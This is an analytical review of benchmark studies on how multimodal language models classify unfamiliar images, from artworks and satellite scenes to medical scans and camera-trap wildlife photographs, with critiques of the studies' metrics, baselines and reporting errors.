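Two studies tested multimodal language models on many kinds of unfamiliar images. Han and colleagues published the first in late 2023. *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Large Multimodal Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) then covered more models and datasets. In both studies, the models recognised everyday objects very well across photographs, paintings and cartoons, had mixed results on camera-trap and satellite images, and performed close to chance on most medical images. This pattern is well supported, but some of the stronger claims are not, in particular that GPT-4V is much more robust than CLIP and that language models beat the state of the art on wildlife images.

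### Design of the two studies

Han and colleagues compared GPT-4V, the first version of Gemini (Gemini Pro Vision), the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, and a small CLIP model on 13 datasets. Seven of the datasets contained natural images, four contained medical images and two contained molecular diagrams. One of the natural-image datasets, VLCS, combines photographs of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people from four older datasets.

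OpenAI's daily request limits determined the size of the tests. At first an account could send 100 requests a day, so the team drew about 180 random images per dataset. When the limit rose to 500 in December 2023, they drew about 1,800. They also collected up to 180 images per dataset that CLIP had misclassified. Every prompt listed all the classes, so these were closed-world tests.

Zhang, Li and colleagues tested 14 multimodal language models and CLIP on 20 datasets. Eleven datasets covered everyday objects, handwritten digits, car interiors, wildlife and satellite scenes, and nine covered medical images and molecular diagrams. The models included GPT-4, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3 and Qwen2-VL, and older open models such as LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4. The researchers attribute the models' failures mainly to a weak link between image features and class names. Including examples in the prompt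 often helped.

*On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the same study, tested the same versions of GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and LLaVA-1.5 as Han and colleagues. It also used many of the same datasets and a prompt modelled on theirs, so it is useful for checking the results. Where the two teams' scores for the same model differ widely, the difference must come from the images, the class list or the scoring.

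### Results by kind of image

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first four columns of scores come from the larger random samples of Han and colleagues, and the last three come from Zhang, Li and colleagues. CLIP B/16 is a smaller model than CLIP L/14.

| Dataset | CLIP B/16 | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4V | Gemini Pro | CLIP L/14 | GPT-4 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (everyday) | 96.1 | 98.2 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
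| Office-Home (everyday) | 77.8 | 70.3 | 88.9 | 92.2 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 92.3 |
| DomainNet (everyday) | 58.2 | 37.0 | 68.0 | 75.4 | 76.7 | 78.4 | 81.0 |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife) | 21.4 | 48.8 | 45.9 | 51.9 | 13.3 | 59.1 | 69.0 |
| iWildCam (wildlife) | 6.4 | 1.4 | 26.5 | 34.3 | 29.6 | 51.7 | 74.8 |
| fMoW (satellite) | 16.1 | 14.7 | 23.8 | 27.1 | 21.1 | 23.2 | 31.2 |
| Camelyon17 (medical) | 49.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 | 53.2 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 48.5 |
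| HAM10000 (medical) | 22.6 | 16.0 | 34.1 | 33.5 | 21.9 | 48.7 | 57.1 |
| NIH-Chest (medical) | 7.6 | 8.9 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 5.0 | 9.8 | 13.4 |

**Everyday objects.** PACS no longer separates the models in the table. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) similarly argues that the standard benchmarks have too few classes and images to test even CLIP properly. DomainNet, with 345 classes, is more informative. Zhang, Li and colleagues suspect, as Han and colleagues do, that similar pictures were in the training data.

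Several older open models scored well on PACS but very poorly on some benchmarks with longer class lists. CogVLM scored 98.3% on PACS, 8.1% on DomainNet and zero on iWildCam. InstructBLIP scored 47.7% on DomainNet but only 0.3% on Office-Home, where random guessing would score about 1.5%. A score that far below chance suggests that the model gave answers the scoring could not match to a class, so scores like these provide little evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar styles.

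The same problem sometimes appears in the models' answers. In one example from the 2024 version, LLaVA described a red brick house as the main subject of a photograph, then chose "dog". In another, from Han and colleagues, GPT-4V correctly described a stylised guitar, then chose "person".

This weakness was already shrinking by 2024. The original Qwen-VL scored 36.5% on DomainNet, 3.8% on fMoW and 0% on iWildCam, while its successor Qwen2-VL scored 75.5%, 34.0% and 47.5%. On PACS, which has only seven names to choose from, the gain was less than 2 points. So some of the improvement probably came from handling long lists better, though Qwen2-VL may also have recognized the images better.

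**Wildlife.** On iWildCam, the same version of GPT-4V scored 26.5% in one study and 52.3% in the other, and the same version of Gemini scored 34.3% and 68.2%. The scores probably differ because the studies used different numbers of classes. Zhang, Li and colleagues write that their test had 206 categories, but they give the accuracy of a random guess as 9.1%, or one in 11. The 206 may come from the number of iWildCam domains, which Han and colleagues list as 206. Choosing among 11 species is much easier than choosing among the full 182, so the 74.8% for Gemini 1.5 does not show that it can identify species from a realistic list.

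TerraIncognita has a similar discrepancy. Its random baseline of 14.3% implies seven classes, but a sample prompt in the 2024 version lists ten. The scores from Han and colleagues are safer to use. In them, LLaVA, GPT-4V and Gemini all score between 45% and 52%, more than twice CLIP's 21.4%. LLaVA did slightly better than GPT-4V on TerraIncognita but failed almost completely on iWildCam, which has a far longer class list.

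The two studies agree closely on fMoW, a dataset of satellite scenes. GPT-4V scored 23.8% in one and 22.0% in the other, Gemini Pro 27.1% and 26.8%, and LLaVA 14.7% and 14.8%. This agreement makes these the most trustworthy of the results on difficult datasets. Qwen2-VL had the highest score in either study at 34.0%, ahead of Gemini 1.5, and Claude 3 scored 11.6%. All of these models scored well above the chance level of 1.6% for 62 classes, but even the best was wrong about two images in three.

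**Medical images.** On Camelyon17, where chance is 50%, GPT-4V scored 51.3% and Gemini Pro scored 53.2%. With a sample of 1,800 images, the margin of error at these accuracies is about 2.3 points either way, so GPT-4V's score is indistinguishable from guessing and Gemini Pro's is only just above it. On CT-XCOV, a set of chest scans with and without COVID-19, GPT-4 scored 52.6% and Gemini 1.5 scored 50.3%, where chance is also 50%.

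In tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, some models scored well above chance on medical images, although the paper concludes that all the models make near-random predictions on all the medical datasets. Gemini 1.5 scored 57.1% on the seven lesion types of HAM10000, four times the chance level. On XCOVFour, a set of chest X-rays with four classes, Qwen2-VL scored 59.1% and MiniGPT-4 scored 63.3%. Healthy chests make up about 37% of that collection, so always answering "healthy" would score only about 37% on a representative sample.

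The HAM10000 results are still weaker evidence of skill than they look. GPT-4V scored 34.1% in one study and 53.0% in the other, and the mix of lesions in the two samples could explain the difference. Moles (melanocytic nevi) are by far the most common class in HAM10000, so a model that favours that label can beat the 14.3% chance level on an unbalanced sample without being able to tell lesions apart. For comparison, Zhang, Li and colleagues cite a published specialist model that reached 96.5%.

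The models that Han and colleagues tested showed no clear skill at classifying molecular diagrams. GPT-4V's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 52.5% when the prompt told it to act as an expert chemist. Han and colleagues call this improvement notable, but a change of 1.1 points across 1,258 scored images is well within sampling error.

### How much depends on the choice of CLIP

Han and colleagues present GPT-4V as clearly stronger than CLIP on everyday objects, with leads of 9.8 points on DomainNet and 11.1 on Office-Home. But they used CLIP ViT-B/16, one of the smaller CLIP models. In the other study, the larger CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 76.7% on DomainNet, 18.5 points above ViT-B/16.

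The images in the second study may have been somewhat easier, but that can't explain most of the difference. Gemini Pro scored 75.4% on DomainNet in one study and 75.3% in the other, while GPT-4V gained 6.8 points. In the 2024 version, the larger CLIP beat both Gemini Pro and GPT-4V on DomainNet, where GPT-4V scored 74.8%. In 2025, the newer GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 beat it by 1.7 and 4.3 points.

Other tests also show a large gap between the two CLIP models. *TRACER* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning, measured the small model at 77.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, and at 48.3% on ImageNet-Sketch. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) measured the larger model at 89.1% and 61.0% on the same tests. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong, the small model scored 50.0% and the larger one 77.5%. Comparing with the small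 model therefore makes contrastive encoders look less robust than they are.

For everyday objects in familiar artistic styles, a large contrastive encoder was roughly as good as the leading multimodal language models of 2023 and only slightly behind those of 2024. The language models had a much bigger advantage on wildlife images. Gemini 1.5 beat the larger CLIP by 45 points on iWildCam and by 56 on TerraIncognita, although the exact gaps are unreliable because the class lists are uncertain.

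Han and colleagues also compared their four models with 20 methods from the DomainBed literature. These methods train a classifier on all but one of a dataset's domains and test it on the remaining one. The best of them, ERM++, averaged 68.9% over five datasets, while GPT-4V averaged 77.7% and Gemini 80.5%. The lead comes almost entirely from three datasets of everyday objects. GPT-4V was 17.2 points ahead of ERM++ on DomainNet, 14.2 on Office-Home and 7.1 on PACS, but 5.3 points behind it on TerraIncognita. The small CLIP also beat all 20 methods on those three datasets, so training on a huge collection of web images explains the lead better than anything specific to language models.

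### Perfect scores on CLIP's mistakes

Han and colleagues interpret GPT-4V's results on medical images that CLIP misclassified, including a perfect score on Camelyon17, as a sign of "robustness in handling complex and challenging visual tasks", but a model could get the same result without using the images.

Suppose a share $\pi$ of the tissue patches contain tumour, and a model answers "tumour" for a share $b$ of them without regard to what they show. Its expected accuracy is

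$$\text{accuracy} = \pi b + (1-\pi)(1-b)$$

If half the patches contain tumour, the accuracy is 50% whatever the value of $b$. Now suppose that CLIP answers "normal" for every patch. It is right on all the normal patches and wrong on all the tumour patches, so the set of CLIP's failures contains only tumour patches. On that set, the accuracy of the other model is simply $b$:

- A model that always answers "tumour" has $b = 1$ and scores 100% on CLIP's failures.
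- A model that always answers "normal", as CLIP does, has $b = 0$ and scores 0%.
- A model that tosses a coin has $b = 0.5$ and scores 50%.

All three score 50% on a balanced random sample. The argument also holds if "tumour" and "normal" are swapped, and the published scores are consistent with either case.

The counts fit this explanation well. CLIP was right on 894 of the 1,800 randomly chosen patches and wrong on 906. If CLIP gave the same answer every time, a model that always gave the opposite answer would be right on 906, only 17 fewer than GPT-4V's 923.

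The molecular diagrams, which also have two classes, produced the same pattern. Across the two datasets, GPT-4V was right on all 359 of CLIP's failures that it answered, and LLaVA was right on one of 360. In the larger random samples, all four models scored between 47.7% and 52.1%. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that BLIP-2, CogVLM and a model they call Intern each scored exactly 0.500 on all four of their molecular datasets. This is another sign of constant answers, because a constant answer on a balanced set gives exactly 0.500, while random guesses would scatter a little around that value.

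With more than two classes, CLIP's failures will usually include several of them, so a constant answer can't get a perfect score. Testing only on images that CLIP got wrong is still unfair to CLIP, which necessarily scores zero. It is probably unfair to LLaVA too, since LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP model as its image encoder and is likely to share some of its mistakes.

On Office-Home, GPT-4V correctly classified 127 of the 164 CLIP failures that it answered, and Gemini 141 of 164. Most of these objects must therefore have been recognisable and correctly labelled, even though the small CLIP model missed them. On TerraIncognita, LLaVA did best on CLIP's failures, classifying 51.7% correctly, compared with 41.1% for GPT-4V.

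The selection of images in OODBench works against contrastive encoders in the same way. Lin and colleagues built a "hard" set of about 18,000 yes-or-no questions from the object labels that all of their contrastive models missed, and a "simple" set of about 22,000 from those that only some missed. The ten models they tested performed poorly, even though the objects were common. Many questions concern small or incidental objects in a busy scene. Because the benchmark selects for contrastive models' errors, it can't show which type of model is more robust.

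### Which results beat the state of the art?

Zhang, Li and colleagues list a previous best result ("SOTA") for each dataset. They write that GPT-4 and Gemini surpass it on DomainNet and iWildCam, but the claim does not hold for iWildCam.

The previous best they give for iWildCam is 0.343, but they cite the paper that introduced LLaVA, which is an unlikely source for a wildlife classification record. The number is identical to Gemini Pro's accuracy in the study by Han and colleagues. If it came from there, it is the zero-shot accuracy of an older multimodal model choosing from a much longer list of species, and it doesn't measure the performance of specialists trained on camera-trap photographs. Researchers also usually rank iWildCam specialists by macro-F1, which can't be compared directly with accuracy.

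None of the 15 models reaches the previous best of 0.380 on fMoW. That score is cited to a paper on selective prediction, in which a model may decline to answer when it is unsure, so it might not be an accuracy over all images. The WILDS benchmark instead uses accuracy in the worst region. The results table doesn't state the metric for these scores. The random baseline for fMoW is printed as 0.116, but random guessing among 62 classes would give 0.016.

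Gemini 1.5's 88.0% on Colored MNIST is probably not comparable with the listed record of 0.721, because the two seem to involve different numbers of classes. The record fits the standard two-class task, where the digit's shape alone allows an accuracy of at most about 75%. But the random baseline of 0.100 implies ten classes, and an example in the 2024 version shows models naming individual digits.

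Gemini 1.5 beats the listed record on six of the eleven non-medical datasets, or four if iWildCam and Colored MNIST are excluded: DomainNet, Office-Home, PACS and NICO++, a collection of everyday objects photographed in varied settings. On PACS the margin is only 0.3 points. The larger CLIP also beats the record on DomainNet, by 11 points, and narrowly on NICO++, so beating the records is not unique to multimodal language models. Either the records were out of date or the sampled images were easier than the full test sets.

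### Misprints and missing answers

Some errors in the published tables change the models' ranking. Han and colleagues report GPT-4V's accuracy on VLCS as 0.888, the highest of the four models, but the counts they report, 1,455 correct out of 1,799, give 0.809. That would put GPT-4V behind LLaVA and Gemini and level with CLIP.

Either figure could be wrong, because CLIP's count is also 1,455 and someone may have copied it into the wrong row. GPT-4V scored 0.797 on the smaller VLCS sample and 0.810 on a version with added noise, which both support the lower figure. The 2024 version of the other study reports 0.872 for GPT-4V, which is closer to the higher figure, but its LLaVA score is also 12 points above the one Han and colleagues reported, so its images may have been easier. If the lower figure, 0.809, is correct, GPT-4V's average over the five DomainBed datasets falls from 77.7% to 76.1%.

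VLCS is a doubtful test because many of its photographs show more than one of the five classes. One picture labelled "bird" shows a person standing beneath a giant model flamingo, and GPT-4V chose "person". In the 2025 study, GPT-4 scored 53.1% on VLCS and LLaVA-1.5 scored 97.5%. It is hard to believe that this gap reflects how well the two models recognise birds and cars.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also report an average of 0.526 for Qwen2-VL over the eleven non-medical datasets, but its individual scores average 0.661. The correct figure moves this open model from the middle of the ranking to third place, behind Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4 and ahead of Claude 3.

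The failed queries also affect the ranking. Han and colleagues say the cause could be a usage limit, a network fault or an image that the model could not handle. On Office-Home, Gemini's 92.2% covers only 1,658 of the 1,800 images. If the missing images counted as errors, Gemini would score 84.9%, below GPT-4V at about 89%. On NIH-Chest, GPT-4V answered only 535 of 1,800 images and got 45 right, so its score would fall from 8.4% to 2.5%. This correction would be too harsh if network faults caused most of the failures, but the published counts don't show whether they did.

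The small samples are less reliable than the team suggests. On DomainNet, GPT-4V's score fell from 83.3% on 180 images to 68.0% on 1,800, and Gemini's fell from 91.0% to 75.4%, although the team reports a consistent trend between the two sample sizes. Random variation alone is unlikely to produce drops that large. CLIP's score rose by a point, so the larger sample was evidently no harder for CLIP.

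### Noise and restyled images

Han and colleagues also tried to create new distribution shifts by altering images from PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, where the models had done well.

Their first alteration, Gaussian noise, made small random changes to the pixels and had little effect on accuracy. On Office-Home, GPT-4V went from 88.9% to 87.4%, Gemini from 92.2% to 92.1%, LLaVA from 70.3% to 68.2% and CLIP from 77.8% to 74.1%. On PACS, no model's score moved by more than half a point. The team suggests that the noisy PACS images might have been part of the training data, but a simpler explanation is that the noise was too weak to obscure the objects. The models tolerated mild noise, but this test doesn't show how they would handle strong noise.

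For the second alteration they used ControlNet, a method for steering an image generator so that its output follows a given structure, such as the outlines in an existing picture. The team describes the resulting images as entirely new to the models. Accuracy did not fall across the board, however, and on two of the datasets some models improved:

- On PACS, CLIP rose from 96.1% to 99.2%, and all four models scored about 99% or more.
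- On VLCS, CLIP rose from 80.8% to 92.4% and LLaVA from 85.2% to 96.2%.
- On Office-Home, every model lost accuracy. GPT-4V fell from 88.9% to 75.5%, Gemini from 92.2% to 79.4%, LLaVA from 70.3% to 61.8% and CLIP from 77.8% to 72.2%.

An image generator tends to draw clear, typical examples of the objects requested, which may be why the PACS and VLCS images became easier. On Office-Home, the small CLIP lost the least accuracy, and GPT-4V's lead over it shrank from 11.1 points to 3.3. This does not support the claim that GPT-4V showed "exceptional stability". Some of the loss could also come from generated pictures that no longer show the labelled object. Testing human viewers on these images would have been a useful check, since the accuracy a perfect model could reach on them is unknown.

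### Newer tests with stronger distortions

LAION-C, the benchmark of artificial distortions described earlier, is a harder test and does include human viewers. Li and colleagues distorted photographs from 16 broad categories, such as "dog", "boat" and "tool", in six ways and at five levels of intensity. They showed 48,000 of the distorted images to 2024 versions of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, using a prompt that explained every category. A random guess would be right 6.25% of the time.

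GPT-4o averaged 54.1% and Gemini 50.2%. The best of the 19 human participants reached 55.2% and the average participant 47.0%, although people saw each image for only 2.5 seconds. The best specialist was EVA, a large image classifier fine-tuned on ImageNet, which reached 67.5%. An OpenAI CLIP model with the same kind of fine-tuning scored 57.8%.

These specialists had an advantage because they had trained on photographs similar to the undistorted ones, which come from ImageNet's validation set. They had never trained on the distortions. The comparison also includes no zero-shot contrastive encoder, so it shows that fine-tuned classifiers can be more robust than GPT-4o to strange distortions of familiar types of photographs, but not that contrastive encoders are more robust.

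The averages hide large differences between the distortions. When the team made alternate squares of the picture lighter and darker, Gemini scored 84.4% and GPT-4o 80.1%, well above the best human's 63.4%. When they rebuilt the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, the best human scored 58.0%, GPT-4o 42.8% and Gemini 34.9%. The small pictures often distracted the models. GPT-4o classified one mosaic of a fruit as a butterfly because many of its tiles contained butterflies. The distorted images still held enough information for a better result, since one image classifier improved from 45.2% to 80.6% after fine-tuning on mosaics.

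Ordinary blur and noise can also reduce accuracy more than the 2023 tests suggested when they are strong and the classes are similar. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (2026) applied both to images of closely related classes and tested Qwen2.5-VL with multiple-choice questions. The strongest blur lowered its accuracy on three datasets from 74.0% to 64.3%, from 94.8% to 80.8% and from 96.7% to 82.9%. The weakest blur never lowered it by much more than a point. With true-or-false questions on the second dataset, the strongest blur lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 61.7%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

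The type of distortion matters as well as its strength. *MMDT* (2025), a broad test of the safety and reliability of multimodal models, found that zoom blur was the most harmful corruption and Van Gogh's style was generally the hardest restyling for GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4V sometimes refused to answer when the distortion was severe, and it scored zero on counting objects under zoom blur. Answering these questions about a picture's content takes more than naming a class, but the results suggest that Gaussian noise was an easier test than some other distortions would have been.

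Fine-tuned specialists can also lose accuracy when the image style changes. In the experiments of *TRACER*, fine-tuning the small CLIP on ImageNet photographs with the established FLYP method raised its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images from 68.3% to 82.7%, but lowered it from 77.7% to 71.3% on the paintings and sculptures of ImageNet-R. The paper's proposed method reached 79.3% on ImageNet-R, only 1.6 points above the model without fine-tuning.

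## Can they identify animals in camera-trap photographs?

A camera trap is a camera, usually fixed to a tree or post, that takes a picture when something moves in front of it. In the broad comparisons, GPT-4V and Gemini had their largest lead over CLIP on these pictures, but neither team tested a model specialized for wildlife on the same images. Several newer studies do include such a model. In the most direct test, BioCLIP, a contrastive encoder trained on pictures of living things, identified about twice as many camera-trap animals as the best small multimodal language model. Larger multimodal language models have done well at choosing among a few common species, but the published tests used models from 2024.

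### Why these photographs are hard

Camera traps take pictures without anyone framing the shot or checking the light. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) lists the visual problems in the TerraIncognita dataset, which comes from the southwestern United States. The light is poor, especially at night, and slow shutter speeds blur moving animals. Vegetation or the edge of the frame hides part of the animal's body, and animals very close to the lens look distorted. Many cameras also switch to infrared at night, which removes the colours that help to tell species apart.

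A model trained on camera-trap photographs can also learn to link a species with a particular tree or rock in the background, because each camera takes thousands of pictures of the same scene. The model then does worse at a new location. *In-Situ Fine-Tuning of Wildlife Models in IoT-Enabled Camera Traps for Efficient Adaptation* (2024) reports a wildlife classifier whose accuracy fell from 78.8% to about 66% at two new locations and to 19.3% at a third. Accuracy also fell within a single location, from 80.6% to 52.1%, as the seasons changed the background.

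Cropping the picture to the animal helps trained classifiers. *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization* (2025) combined MegaDetector, a program that finds animals in camera-trap images, with two classifiers. This removed 42% to 75% of the errors that a single classifier made on three datasets.

Rare species are also difficult to identify, because a camera may photograph them only a few times a year, which leaves few images for training or testing.

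### Small general models against BioCLIP

Many camera traps have no reliable network connection, so a model has to run on a small computer in the field. In *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?*, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues (2026) tested four multimodal language models small enough for this: Qwen3-VL with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Google's Gemma3 with 4 billion. They compared these models with BioCLIP, which has only 300 million parameters. BioCLIP works like CLIP but was trained on curated biological images, so it is both a contrastive encoder and a specialist.

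The team collected camera-trap images of 96 species from six public collections. For comparison, they used photographs of the same species from iNaturalist, a website where people share pictures of wildlife. These "clean" photographs are usually sharper and better framed. The main test was closed-world, meaning the models chose from the 96 species names, so a random guess would be right about 1% of the time. The team tested each model on 200 images from each source. They gave the language models three versions of every image, one cropped to the animal, one in full, and one in full with a box drawn around the animal. The table averages the language models' scores across the three versions, while BioCLIP's scores are for cropped images only.

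| Model | Clean photographs | Camera-trap images | Drop (points) | Share of accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP | 89.0% | 71.0% | 18.0 | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 56.5% | 34.2% | 22.3 | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 36.7% | 25.2% | 11.5 | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 39.2% | 22.8% | 16.3 | 58% |
| Gemma3 4B | 30.5% | 18.2% | 12.3 | 60% |

BioCLIP was also much faster. On a laptop it took about half a second per image, compared with an average of 30 seconds for Qwen3-VL 8B.

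The language models named the correct species in 37% to 44% of cases and the correct order, a much broader group, in 77% to 80%. Some species were hard to identify because they look like a close relative. The models identified only 3.1% of mule deer, which they tended to confuse with another deer of the same genus. The aardvark has no close lookalike, yet the models recognised only 17.1% of aardvarks, and their wrong answers were spread across unrelated animals. Better photographs might help the models identify the deer, but the models probably lack the information needed to recognise aardvarks.

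### Absolute drop and share of accuracy kept

There are two obvious ways to measure what a model loses when it moves from clean photographs to camera-trap images:

$$\text{drop} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{trap}} \qquad \text{share kept} = \frac{A_{\text{trap}}}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

BioCLIP's score falls 18.0 points, from 89.0 to 71.0, so it keeps about 80% of its original score. Qwen3-VL 8B's score falls 22.3 points, from 56.5 to 34.2, so it keeps about 61%.

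Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues use the absolute drop, find no statistically clear difference between the two models, and conclude that poor image quality explains the loss, rather than a weakness of general-purpose models. But Qwen3-VL loses a larger share of its correct answers than BioCLIP does, about two in five compared with one in five.

The absolute drop makes weak models look more robust, because a model with low accuracy has less accuracy to lose. Qwen3-VL 4B has the smallest drop in the table, but it misidentifies three out of four camera-trap animals. The share of accuracy kept favors strong models, because it doesn't account for how few errors they made to begin with. BioCLIP's error rate rises 2.6-fold, from 11% to 29%, while Qwen3-VL 8B's rises only 1.5-fold, from 43.5% to 65.8%. So the results don't settle which model is more robust. For choosing a camera-trap model, accuracy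 on camera-trap images matters more, and BioCLIP's is far higher.

Several limits of the study affect these figures:

- **Image crops.** BioCLIP saw camera-trap images only in cropped form. On cropped images alone, Qwen3-VL 8B went from 54.5% to 32.0%, a drop of 22.5 points with 59% of its accuracy kept, so the different crops barely change the comparison.
- **Sample size.** The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 10.4 to 25.6 points for BioCLIP and 16.8 to 27.8 for Qwen3-VL 8B. The second interval is probably too narrow. Its width is what 600 independent images per source would give, but the 600 answers came from 200 images shown in three versions.
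- **Non-answers.** The scoring counts a missing answer as an error. Qwen3-VL 2B failed to answer 48.7% of the closed-world questions about camera-trap images, compared with 1.2% to 3.0% for the two larger Qwen models. If that rate applies to the whole sample, the smallest model was right on about 44% of the images it did answer, though these may have been the easier ones.
- **Compressed weights.** The team stored the language models' weights at low precision (4-bit quantization), as people usually do on small devices, but did not compress BioCLIP. Some of BioCLIP's lead may come from this.

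The team repeated the test on 18 species, with 20 images of each species from each source. Accuracy fell by 9.6 to 26.2 points in the closed-world version, so a different mix of species in the two sources can't explain the drop. But both tests used the same six collections, so they don't show how the models would perform at a new site.

### Names that do not exist

In an open-world version, Zhou, Siripuram and colleagues asked the language models for a scientific name and looked up the answers in the taxonomy of GBIF, an international biodiversity database. In the larger set of 1,949 answers, 9.6% named species that do not exist. The model attached an invented species name to a real genus in 6.3% of answers, and invented the genus too in 3.3%. On the 18-species set, 5.9% of the names were invented.

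Gemma3 4B invented names three to eight times as often as the Qwen models, and the larger Qwen models did so less often than the smaller ones. The four models ranked in the same order on both sets of images, so this is one of the study's firmer results, though it covers only models with up to 8 billion parameters.

If a model invents a species name, software can catch it with a database lookup. More often, the model gives the real name of the wrong species, which is harder to catch. A check against a regional species list would flag an African antelope reported in Idaho, but not one local deer species reported as another.

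### How finely can they name an animal?

*How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?* (Rayeed, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examines where open-world naming fails. Its benchmark, Bio-VQA, includes 100,000 pictures from ten groups of organisms, and models must name the organism at each level from phylum (a very broad group, such as animals with a backbone and their close relatives) to species. The researchers tested 18 open models with 4 to 38 billion parameters.

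On average, the models named the phylum correctly 72.5% of the time, the family 38.2%, the genus 24.7% and the full scientific name 12.3%. Half of the pictures belong to one phylum, so a model could score 50% at that level by always naming it, which makes the 72.5% less impressive. The best model reached 26.9% on scientific names, compared with 54.4% for BioCLIP-2, the successor to BioCLIP. Increasing model size improved accuracy mainly at the broad levels. Going from 8 to 38 billion parameters raised InternVL3's accuracy by 18.7 points for the class (such as birds or mammals) but by only 6.5 points for the scientific name.

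The comparison gives BioCLIP-2 an advantage, as Rayeed and colleagues acknowledge. It was trained on the collection that supplied the test pictures, and it chose from a fixed list of names, while the language models had to produce the name. This part of the benchmark also doesn't test camera-trap images specifically, so it is evidence about the models' knowledge of species, not their ability to handle blur or darkness.

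When the team asked for an animal or plant's common name, the models averaged 3.9% accuracy without options and 64.5% with four options. The team concludes that the models recognise names that they cannot recall. That is probably part of the explanation, but the three wrong options were picked at random from the same class, which makes the test easier. The models also did three times better on scientific names than on common names for the same pictures. Many species have several common names, so some of the common names marked wrong may have been acceptable alternatives.

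Large proprietary models have a similar weakness with insects. *TerraIncognita* (2025), an insect benchmark unrelated to the camera-trap dataset of the same name, reports that GPT-4o had an F1 score of 88.9% when identifying the order of known insects but 0.4% when identifying the species. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 88.8% and 3.0%. Most insect species are harder to tell apart in a photograph than large mammals, so these results are weak evidence of how well the same models would identify zebras and lions.

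### Looking up labelled photographs

A model that can't recall a species could instead compare the new picture with labelled ones. Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *DeepTaxon*, built such a system for 10,000 iNaturalist species. It works in three steps:

1. An image encoder compares the new photograph with 400,000 labelled photographs and finds the 16 species with the most similar pictures.
2. The system puts four pictures of each candidate species into the prompt, with their names.
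3. A multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, compares them with the new photograph. It then picks one of the 16 species or answers that none of them fits.

Without further training, Qwen2.5-VL chose the right species in 24.9% of cases. Taking the species of the most similar photograph was right in 34.6%, so adding the language model made the result worse. Giving the model more pictures lowered its accuracy further, from 32.8% with four candidate species and one picture of each to 21.6% with 32 candidates and four pictures of each.

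The team then trained the model on about 76,000 worked comparisons, which raised its accuracy to 57.8%. Reinforcement learning on harder cases raised it to 60.1%. With 32 candidates, the trained model reached 61.6%, because it had learned to use the extra pictures that had made the untrained model less accurate.

The first step limits what the system can achieve, because the language model can't choose a species that the search missed. The option to answer "none of these" is also unreliable for living things. When the team showed the system butterflies missing from the labelled collection, it recognised only 15.6% as new and gave each of the others the name of another species.

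Wang and colleagues did not test camera-trap images, but simpler retrieval has worked well on them. Alencar, Cunha and dos Santos (2026), in *Advancing Biodiversity Monitoring by Integrating Multimodal AI Models into Camera Trap Workflow*, cite an accuracy of 83.2% on camera-trap images from the southwestern United States for retrieval with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text. This approach needs labelled photographs but no language model.

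### Moving to another continent

Santamaria and colleagues studied a larger geographic shift. They trained models on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection from Tanzania, and tested them on TerraIncognita. One baseline, a CLIP model with an adapter (a small trainable layer added to a frozen model), had an accuracy of 84.8% on new images from the Serengeti and 16.2% on one of the two American test sets. CLIP without training on the Serengeti scored 34.7% on the same American images, so the training lowered accuracy there.

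Only part of the fall from 84.8% to 16.2% comes from the change in scenery. The two collections also contain different animals, and in the American test the model had to name species absent from its adapter training data.

WildIng, the team's own system, uses a multimodal language model to describe the animal instead of naming it. LLaVA-1.5 writes a description of the cropped picture, and ChatGPT writes descriptions of each species. The system then compares both the picture and its description with the species descriptions. With *v* for the vector of the picture, *l* for that of LLaVA's description and $t_c$ for that of species *c*, the score is:

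$$s(c) = \alpha \cos(v, t_c) + (1-\alpha)\cos(l, t_c)$$

The team set α to 0.5, weighting the two comparisons equally. The idea is that a phrase such as "black and white stripes" stays the same when the background changes. *Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) describes a similar earlier system, WildMatch, which used a model trained to describe animals in the terms that experts use and matched the descriptions to a knowledge base.

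WildIng scored 50.1% and 40.0% on the two American test sets, compared with 27.5% and 16.2% for the CLIP adapter. LLaVA's descriptions contributed little on the second set, where the same system scored 39.1% without them. The source of the species descriptions mattered more, as accuracy on the first set fell to between 28.8% and 29.7% when they came from three open language models instead of ChatGPT.

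Local training data made a much larger difference. WildCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on camera-trap images, scored 37.5% on the second American set after training on Serengeti images and 84.5% after training on TerraIncognita. According to Google Research's *Where wild things roam*, an Australian project also used local data, training Google's camera-trap model, SpeciesNet, on species found only in Australia.

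BioCLIP scored only 21.1% and 14.5% on the American sets in this study, below plain CLIP. This is hard to reconcile with its 71.0% on 96 species in the edge-device study. The class names may be one reason, since a model trained on species names might perform poorly with broad labels such as "bird", but the team did not test this. Given these conflicting results, a specialist model is worth testing on local images before relying on it.

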